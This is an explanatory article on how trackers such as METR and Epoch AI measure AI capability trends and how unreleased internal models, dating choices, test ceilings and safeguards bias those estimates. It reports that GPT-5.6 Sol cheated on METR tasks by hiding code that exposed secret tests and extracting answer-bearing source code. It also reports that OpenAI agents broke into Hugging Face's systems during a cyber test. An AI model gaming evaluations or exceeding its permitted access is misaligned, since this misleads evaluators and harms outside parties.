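# Tracking AI capabilities when the strongest models are unreleased

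## How outsiders measure AI progress and what they cannot see

Public knowledge of how capable artificial intelligence (AI) has become rests largely on a few outside projects, called trackers, that test successive models and publish the trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks how long a task a model can complete. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Trackers can test only the models they have access to, and the companies that build the strongest models usually use them internally before anyone else can. Some of those models are released later, sometimes in a modified form, and others remain internal. The highest-scoring model on a public chart may therefore not be the most capable one that exists.

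### The stages of a model's life

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text and other data, then trains it further to behave as an assistant, saving snapshots along the way. Internal use can start before training ends. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. A model at this stage is an internal model. The developer may then let selected evaluators or government bodies test the model before any general release. After that, it can give access to a few chosen organisations (a restricted release), open the model to the public (a general release), or do neither.

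Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview went through most of these stages in early 2026. According to its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, early signs in training pointed to unusually strong capabilities. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before wide internal use, to check whether the model might damage the company's infrastructure. Staff got an early version on 24 February. METR, Epoch AI and several government organisations tested the model before any release. Anthropic's own tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and the company decided to give it only to a few partners, for defensive security work.

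Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes the early internal checkpoint that staff first used from the much stronger April version that those partners received. The date of first internal use can therefore refer to a weaker system than the one outsiders eventually see under the same name.

Anthropic's next model of this class came out in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026), so "the model" and "the product" are no longer the same thing. A developer may also decide not to release a model at all. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed an internal model in August 2026 that appeared more powerful than its best Mythos model, and said it had no plan to release it. A year earlier, Stix and colleagues had thought it likely that a growing number of the most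 capable systems would be used only inside the companies that developed them, possibly for as long as they were in use. They also quoted the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert synthesis written for governments: "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments."

### How a time horizon is computed

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model is predicted to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. A task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to speed up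 a tool for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips.

Human times come first. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, in more than 800 timed attempts that add up to 2,529 hours. The length of a task is, in general, the geometric mean of the successful attempts, though the researchers had to estimate it for 21 tasks. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

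$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which $p$ is 80%.

Kwa and colleagues put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the original study, at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 15 minutes. With natural logarithms, those two points imply a $\beta$ of almost exactly 1, which simplifies the odds of success to $h/t$. On a 15-minute task, the odds are 59 to 15, or roughly 4 to 1, which is an 80% success rate. They fall to about 1 to 2 (33%) on a two-hour task and about 1 to 8 (11%) on an eight-hour task. A model with a one-hour horizon can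 therefore finish some day-long tasks and still fail about a third of half-hour ones.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not imply an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the work, who are more like freelance contractors than employees who know the project.

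Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against the date its developer first publicly announced the model. They found that the horizon doubled every 212 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. Using the announcement date is reasonable, since it is usually the only date outsiders have, but a model may have first worked long before then. METR describes its series as covering public models, and its newest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also cover only public models.

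Even without secrecy, the most capable models would be hard to measure. By May 2026 the best models could do so much of the task set that METR marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The November update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and the results are uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always produce the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both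 are factors of ten. Describing a gap between two models as "one doubling" is therefore incomplete without saying where on the scale it lies.

### How the ECI puts different tests on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a score. Each one distinguishes models only within a narrow range of ability, because weak models all score near zero on a hard benchmark and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. Different models have also taken different benchmarks, which makes their scores hard to compare. The ECI uses item response theory, a statistical method used in education to compare pupils who sit different exams.

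Models and tests can be put on a single scale when their results overlap. Suppose one model took an easy test and a medium test, and a stronger model took the medium test and a hard one. The medium test shows how far apart the two models are, and their other results then help place the easy and hard tests on the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It used 1,324 scores, which covered only about a fifth of the possible pairings but were enough to link all the models and benchmarks.

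The formula has the same shape as METR's:

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. The fit estimates all three at once, and it bases difficulty entirely on models' scores, not on how long tasks take humans. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

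The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two. Epoch AI reports that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. The best publicly tested score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024. In Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5 and a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval is wider than five months of progress at that rate, so a gap of a point or two may not mean much.

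One number cannot describe a model completely. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Developers can also train towards particular benchmarks. For an unreleased model, the bigger obstacle is a lack of data. Epoch AI rates a model only if it has at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after normalisation, so a single impressive result from inside a company is not enough for an ECI score.

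Anthropic has such data for its own models, and in 2026 it built an internal version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). The AECI keeps Epoch AI's statistical approach and combines Epoch AI's public data with Anthropic's own results. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores directly with public ECI scores because only a few models and tests link the public and private data.

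The AECI covers models that outsiders cannot test. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the unreleased Model 2 scored 1.5 AECI points above Mythos 5. However, outsiders cannot rerun most of the tests. Like METR's task set, the index is also less precise for the strongest models. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score had wide error bars. Anthropic calculated that its recent rate of improvement was 1.86 to 4.3 times its earlier rate, depending on where it split the trend.

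### Who relies on these series

Forecasters rely heavily on METR's time-horizon estimates. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called the series the best benchmark available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how such an extrapolation can go wrong. On 14 January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra extended the trend, added something for a possible acceleration, and arrived at a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a very wide interval of 5.3 to 66. By early March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative. It seems very likely that Opus 4.6 already existed in some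 form when she made it. If so, part of what she was trying to predict had already happened, and she could not have seen it in METR's chart.

The METR chart is a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*, according to Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Developers use the indices in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one, and the company examined the AECI trend when it judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed it. Outside evaluators have started to use the AECI too. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's scores since that month. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence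 that the evaluators had found most informative, so METR could not publish all of its grounds for its wider conclusions about AI-driven research at the company.

The series also draw on one another. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* states that the horizons on Epoch's site come directly from METR. *Frontier Lag* (2026) uses the ECI to audit how far the models in academic studies trail the frontier. If the ECI leaves out the strongest models, those models trail the best existing AI by more than the audit can show. Agreement between two publications is weaker evidence than it looks when both rely on the same list of released models.

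### Two frontiers and two kinds of error

The true frontier is the capability of the most capable AI model that exists at a given date, released or not, while the public frontier counts only models that the general public can use at that date. A tracker of public models can at best measure the public frontier, and it often trails even that because testing takes time. METR says that a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

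Treating the public frontier as the true one can cause two errors in a tracker. Level bias is error in its estimate of how capable the best AI is now, and slope bias is error in its estimate of how fast AI is improving. A clock that is always ten minutes slow has only level bias, but one that loses a minute every hour has slope bias, which makes its level bias grow through the day.

Ordinary measurement error can also affect estimates of AI time horizons more than estimates of their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, if it were as large as the differences between individual people, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

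Unreleased models can also distort the apparent rate of progress, but not if developers always hold back their best models for the same length of time and release them unchanged. In that case, the public curve is the true curve shifted later, so it understates capabilities at every moment but shows the correct doubling times. The public curve would rise more slowly than the true one if the delay grew, and faster if it shrank. If a leading developer stopped releasing its best models, its public curve could go flat while its internal models kept improving, and an observer with only the public chart could easily mistake that for a slowdown in AI.

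How far the best AI on the chart trails the best existing AI can be measured in time or in capability. The release lag is the time from a model's first internal use to its general release. The capability gap is the difference between the true and the public frontier on a stated measure at one date, and its size depends heavily on the measure. Mowshowitz estimates that Model 2's lead of 1.5 AECI points over Mythos 5 represented about a month of progress, but he also points to a big jump on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers.

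## Checking which models a tracker counts

Any estimate of the true frontier has to start from the public record, which trackers build by different rules. For each point on a chart, it helps to know why the model was included, who ran the tests, which date is plotted and how long the result took to appear. The answers differ between METR's time-horizon page, Epoch AI's ECI and the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. None of the three is a list of the most capable models in existence.

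### Which models get in

METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable. Its chart therefore omits internal models, including any that METR has already tested, and public models that lack a reliable estimate. METR has limited capacity, so it measures some releases late and skips others. It warns readers not to treat its reporting as "a complete record of the most capable models". In early September 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon.

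At that time, the newest entry in the page's update log was from 8 May. In June, METR had published written summaries of its tests of two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither was on the chart. The chart alone showed a public frontier almost four months old. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November.

METR also uses the word "public" loosely. It put Claude Mythos Preview on the chart in May, when only selected organisations could use it, so a model apparently only has to be announced to count as public. Most points on the chart belong to the public frontier, but at least one shows a model ahead of anything the general public could use.

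Epoch AI's index, the ECI, includes a model once enough test scores exist for it. The index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes 32 from leaderboards run by other organisations, and relies on developers' own reports for the remaining 14. Those 14 are mostly old tests, such as MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The best current models get nearly everything right on tests like these, so even a full set of 14 developer-reported scores would add very little information about a frontier model. In practice, a new model enters the index only after Epoch AI or several leaderboards have gained access to it. Epoch AI says that when a notable model is missing, the most likely reason is that Epoch AI is still collecting scores. METR's leaderboard is one of the 32, so a model that METR doesn't test has one fewer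 possible source of scores for the ECI.

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index as a weighted average of nine evaluations, with a quarter of the weight each on knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The company sends requests to models through an API (application programming interface), so it cannot score a model it has no API access to.

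The two indices also count models differently. Artificial Analysis can list one model at several settings, and its log of new evaluations has a separate entry for "Kimi K3 (low)". Epoch AI combines the settings and keeps the highest score on each benchmark. A fair comparison should use a model's best setting in both indices.

METR does not always run most of the tests in the evaluations it publishes. Its summary for Claude Mythos 5.1 rested mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). METR added a few tests of its own over 10 business days. It had the same amount of time with Claude Opus 5.5, on which it ran five tasks (METR, 2026). These summaries can be more up to date than the time-horizon chart, but they are a different kind of evidence and should not be plotted on the same trend line.

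### How long a result takes to appear

METR needs one to two weeks or more for an evaluation, and computing takes up little of that time. Its staff first set up access and try the model on a small set of development tasks, which they use to choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set. These roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but often the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. Afterwards, several people review the runs that look like cheating, and METR checks whether the model's budget of tokens, the small pieces of text it reads and writes, was large enough.

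The total delay varies much more than this. METR added OpenAI's o3 on 16 April 2025, its release date in Epoch AI's data, so METR must have had access beforehand. METR took 15 days after release to add Claude Opus 4.6, and it did not add Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, until 3 February 2026.

Delays before release are harder to see. METR (2026) dates its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September but published them on 9 November, 47 days later. In a separate report, METR calls the same snapshot "Model 3 Early". A reader matching models by name could easily count the snapshot twice, or date it to November.

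The date of an Artificial Analysis score matters as well as the date of the model. One component of the index, AA-Briefcase, tests models on long business projects, compares their work in pairs and gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess. The company freezes that rating when it adds a model to the index. It also changes the tests, and the index went from version 4.1.1 in July 2026 to 5.0.1 later that year. A difference between scores from two versions may therefore come from the tests rather than the models. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of language models, stores the date of each data pull for this reason.

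### The dates of Claude Mythos Preview

METR tested Mythos Preview in March 2026, after its first internal use on 24 February. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and gave selected partners access. On 8 May, METR added it to the chart with a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The public first got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June.

A chart can plot each model by only one of these dates. METR's original paper used announcement dates, while ErnestScribbler describes the chart as plotting horizon against release date. For most models, the two dates are the same or close. Mythos Preview's announcement came with a restricted release, and the public got a different model two months later.

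A comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, with its 5 February release and 12-hour horizon, shows how much the choice matters. If Mythos Preview is at exactly 16 hours, the step between them is $\log_2(16/12)$, or 0.415 of a doubling. Dividing the days between the two points by 0.415 gives the implied doubling time:

| Date used for Mythos Preview | Days after Opus 4.6's release | Implied doubling time |
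|---|---|---|
| 24 February, first internal use | 19 | 46 days |
| March, METR's test | 24 to 54 | 58 to 130 days |
| 7 April, announcement and restricted release | 61 | 147 days |
| 8 May, METR's publication | 92 | 222 days |
| 9 June, general release of Fable 5 | 124 | 299 days |

None of these doubling times is a usable estimate of how fast AI was improving. The 16-hour figure is a minimum, and the two models' intervals overlap so much that the data are consistent with no growth. But the scores are the same in every row, so the choice of date alone changes the doubling time by a factor of more than six.

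Only the April row dates both models the same way, by announcement. Opus 4.6 was presumably also used inside Anthropic before its release. If that lasted six weeks, as it did for Mythos Preview, the internal dates would also be 61 days apart and the doubling time would again be 147 days. Even so, the April date is six weeks later than the 16-hour model's first internal use.

METR labels the point "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", so the score comes from a weaker checkpoint than the April version. Plotting it at 7 April therefore combines the older checkpoint's score with the newer one's date. The most accurate correction would be to test the April version. Without that test, the score belongs in March at the latest, with a note that the April version would probably score higher.

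### The 16-hour ceiling

A model can also look weaker than it is because the tests are too easy. METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours because its task set has so few tasks that long. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so each is a fifth of the direct evidence in that range. Success on a one-hour task provides almost no evidence about whether a model could manage a 40-hour one. METR described the Mythos Preview result as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks".

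The tasks provide less evidence than their number suggests. METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions that the roughly 230 tasks come from only about 80 families of related tasks. Cotra adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more often estimated than measured.

Choices in the analysis also matter more near the ceiling. In March, METR corrected an error in its statistical model, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It calculated that capping task length at eight hours would lower them by another 10 to 15%. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. Most of these effects are as large as several weeks or months of progress, so they could hide a release lag or be mistaken for one.

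This problem predates Mythos Preview. METR had expanded its task set in January, and in its progress report for February, METR (2026) already described the new version as nearly saturated. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit to what the model could do, but did not find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices on an open-ended research task. METR thought the results were consistent with roughly on-trend progress, partly because of additional evidence from Anthropic.

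The ceiling causes level bias at first. If several successive models all score "at least 16 hours", it also causes slope bias, because the chart goes flat while the models keep improving. Anyone fitting a trend should enter such a result as a minimum, as medical researchers do when they record that a patient who is still alive at the end of a study survived at least that long. Even the minimum is uncertain for Mythos Preview, because its interval starts at 8.5 hours.

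### Safeguards and weak elicitation

The product that the public gets may perform worse than the model behind it. Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. If the share of rerouted requests is $r$, the score on a test is

$$s = (1-r)\,s_{\text{strong}} + r\,s_{\text{weak}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the strong model would score 90% and the weak one 60%. On a general test where the safeguards reroute 5% of the questions to the weak model, the product scores 88.5%, close to the strong model's score. On a cybersecurity test where they reroute 80%, it scores 66%, and most of the strong model's advantage disappears. The effect of safeguards therefore depends heavily on the subject.

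Blocked questions probably affect broad indices only slightly. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that a model's score may fall when every available API blocks a question, but considers the effect immaterial. The risk is greater for the security tests in Epoch AI's list, such as ExploitBench and Cybench, and for the cybersecurity tasks in METR's set.

This type of understatement can occur without any release lag, because a company could release a model on the day it finished training and still give the public a product that performs much worse on certain subjects. The best check is to test both versions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked the usual safeguards. METR's June summary, by contrast, is about Mythos 5, so its results do not necessarily apply to Fable 5.

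An internal model can also be a different snapshot from its public counterpart, even when both have the same safeguards. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) noticed that two internal models on METR's chart of AECI scores had the same dates as public ones. The scores within each pair were 1.6 to 1.7 points apart, or about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year. The commenter inferred from the matching dates that each pair came from the same pretrained model. This is a plausible guess, and if it is right, confusing two snapshots can matter about as much as a short release lag.

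A model may also score low because of weak elicitation, meaning that evaluators didn't give it the instructions, tools or time it needed to perform as well as it can. METR chooses a scaffold for each model. Artificial Analysis deliberately tests every model under the same conditions, which makes its comparisons fairer but may leave some ability unused. On AutomationBench, one of its tests of office work, each model gets one attempt at each task and at most 50 turns. A developer that has spent months fitting its tools to its own model could probably get better results from it. Evaluators may also need more than 10 business days to learn how a new model works best.

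### Errors that make models look too strong

Some errors push scores up, so adding a correction for unreleased models to a public score can produce too high an estimate. For example, if a model's training data included the test questions or their answers (contamination), its score partly reflects memory. To protect its private tasks, METR runs open models only through providers that do not retain data, and Artificial Analysis uses a private set of 657 tasks for AutomationBench. Epoch AI's own tests and the independent leaderboards reduce the risk from cherry-picked developer scores, but not the risk from training towards particular benchmarks.

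Epoch AI's practice of keeping a model's best score across settings can have a similar effect. If a model is equally good at four settings and each result has a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the four will be about 2 points too high on average. The practice is reasonable because some settings are better than others, but a model tested at more settings has more chances of a lucky score.

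Cheating can cause a much larger error. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR began measuring the model's time horizon but found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the cheating attempts.

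The way an evaluator counts cheating can more than double a model's measured time horizon. In the simplified formula from METR's original data, the odds of success are $h/t$, where $h$ is the time horizon and $t$ is the task length. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of 16-hour tasks without cheating and cheats on another 20%. If cheating counts as failure, the odds are 2 to 3 and the horizon is about 10.7 hours. If those attempts are left out, the odds are even and the horizon is 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the odds are 3 to 2 and the horizon is 24 hours. METR notes that the prompts in the scaffold can also influence how often a model cheats, so two evaluators might see different rates.

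A high score may also exaggerate how useful a model is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores. This result doesn't contradict the ECI's ranking of the models, but a correction to an ECI score should be treated as a statement only about benchmarks unless there is separate evidence about real work.

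### A short audit checklist

- Record how outsiders could use the model at the time: general release, restricted release or announcement only.
- Look for strong models that the tracker has skipped, and check when it last added one.
- Identify the exact snapshot, its settings and its safeguards. Look for labels such as "early", and for a second name in other reports.
- Find out who ran each test and who supplied the scores.
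- Write down the dates of first internal use, testing, announcement, general release and publication. Use the same kind of date for every model in a trend.
- For an index that changes, note the version and the day of the data pull.
- Count the tasks at the hard end of the test. If there are only a few, treat a top score as a minimum.
- Check how the evaluator handled blocked requests, cheating and possible contamination, and how much effort went into elicitation.

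## Estimating how long models stay unreleased

Even a carefully dated public record covers only the models that outsiders have been able to test. Estimating how far that record trails the frontier requires knowing the release lag, which is the time between a model's first internal use and its release. Companies announce their releases but seldom publish the date of first internal use, so most estimates combine a known release date with an inferred date of first use.

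The quality of that inference varies a lot with the evidence. A dated document from the developer is usually the best evidence of what the developer had and when, although the developer decides what goes into it. A dated test by an outside body proves that the model existed by that day, which gives a minimum for how long it stayed unreleased. Press reports are weaker, especially when their sources are anonymous. Informal guesses by well-connected people are weaker still, but for older models there is often little else.

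### GPT-4, o1 and the choice of a starting date

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about seven months after it finished pretraining, the first stage of training. It released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, after keeping it secret for about ten months. Both figures come from *How useful is the information you get*, an essay by Buck and Anders about what employees of AI companies know before everyone else, published by the safety organisation Redwood Research. Buck and Anders are well-informed outsiders, and their account is informal.

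Neither figure is strictly a release lag. The seven months for GPT-4 include the later training that turned a text predictor into an assistant, when staff could not yet have used the finished model. The ten months for o1 start in November 2023, by which time OpenAI had something called Q*, which Buck and Anders treat as an early form of o1. Q* may have been much weaker than the model released the following September. If so, the public learned about a promising method ten months late, but o1's full capability was unreleased for less time than that.

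Estimates of the lag can vary widely when the start date is vague, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had trained the model 9 to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, about seven and three months before he wrote. The lag was therefore two to five months if he meant the older version, or six to nine if he meant the newer one. He also did not say whether he was counting from the end of pretraining or the end of all training.

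A model can also be public knowledge long before outsiders can use it. According to Epoch AI's model data, OpenAI's o3 was published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. The full release lag must have been longer, since OpenAI had o3 before announcing it. But forecasters could take o3 into account after the December announcement, whereas outsiders could not do this for GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022. For forecasting, the time before outsiders learn about a model can matter more than the time before they can use it.

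### GPT-6 Astra inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published much more about GPT-6 Astra, but not the date staff first used it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page for business customers, dates the internal rollout to "weeks before launch". Several other OpenAI documents help narrow down the date.

OpenAI's Astra model was probably in training by 20 July 2026, 45 days before its launch on 3 September. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training while dealing with a security incident, in which its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on "Astra-class" models between that day and 6 August, mostly to test new safety and security measures. The company also paused some of Astra's training for two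 weeks after the incident, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Weaker support comes from Vaughan's *OpenAI Astra and the Multi-Agent Horizon* (2026), a personal blog post reporting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, previewed the model to US senators on 29 and 30 July.

The first clear sign that OpenAI was using Astra, not just training it, is from 7 August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its safety policy. OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, so some internal activities must already have been under way at least 27 days before launch.

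"First internal use" can mean the date when the first few testers get access to a model or the date when most researchers do, and the lag is longer if it is counted from the earlier date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, under the new rules, Astra models had to pass an alignment evaluation (a check on whether a model behaves as intended) before internal use. They then went through a period of restricted use before OpenAI made them more widely available to staff as coding agents. The earlier date is the right one for measuring the true frontier, because the capability exists as soon as one person can use it, but the later date is probably better for judging how much the model speeds up a company's own research.

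The end date is also slightly uncertain. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that Astra went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, with access for paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow "in the coming days". Two days later, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, was already referring to the time when Astra "wasn't generally available", so the general release probably came within two days of the launch. The most advanced cybersecurity capabilities stayed with a small group of testers, so in that field Astra's launch was only a restricted release.

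Astra spent at least four weeks, and more likely six or more, in some kind of internal use. Part of that time was unusual. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over the previous several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Subtracting all of those weeks would not give a normal lag, because the pauses also held up training, and the Astra released to the public in September was presumably better than the one that existed in July.

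OpenAI was also preparing Astra's successors before Astra came out. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, noted that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company restarted a large run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, six days before the launch. When a company releases a model, it may already have a better one.

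### Models with no release date

Anthropic's Model 2 is the best-documented example of a strong model with no planned release. Anthropic disclosed it in a Risk Report, one of its regular assessments of the dangers its models pose. The company published the report on 14 August 2026, but it covered events only up to 15 July, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out. In the 9 June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had called that model the most capable it had ever trained, so Model 2 presumably surpassed it between 9 June and 15 July. Outsiders therefore learned about Model 2 30 to 66 days later, and only because Anthropic chose to tell them.

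Anthropic considered Model 2 a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller step than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Its lead on the AECI was small, but the gap looks larger on the test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. Mowshowitz quotes scores of 62.8% for Model 2, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 scored below its predecessor, which suggests that this test is noisy or measures something narrower than general capability, so Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 may exaggerate the difference. Mowshowitz suspects that the AECI understates the difference, because Anthropic may not have bothered to give an internal model a full set of general skills.

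When Axios asked about Model 2, Anthropic replied that it routinely trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", and that Model 2 was one of these. This is plausible, and it is a fair answer to the suspicion that the company was withholding a finished product. It also means that Model 2 has no release lag, because Anthropic never planned to release it. But staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and an exploratory model used this way can still set the true frontier.

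OpenAI has had similar cases. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased and unnamed OpenAI model played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, and that the company has since deactivated it. In late September, the press reported that OpenAI had dropped its plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra, expected in October, after internal tests found problems with safety, alignment and the way the model handled tasks. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes the model as both dropped and delayed, while Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected a delay. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, so withholding version 6.1 may have held back the public frontier for only a couple of months.

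Leaving out models that remain unreleased can distort an average lag. Suppose a company releases nine models after two months each and never releases a tenth. The average lag of its released models is two months, but the tenth model may matter most for the true frontier. It makes sense to record an unreleased model's lag so far as a minimum, just as a score at the 16-hour ceiling should count as a minimum.

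Anthropic has made such open-ended lags more likely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If Anthropic already had a stronger model that day, nobody can yet calculate its release lag. The pause widens the gap between the public frontier and the true one. The company also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, which slows the true frontier and so limits how fast the gap can widen.

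### Mathematical proofs as evidence

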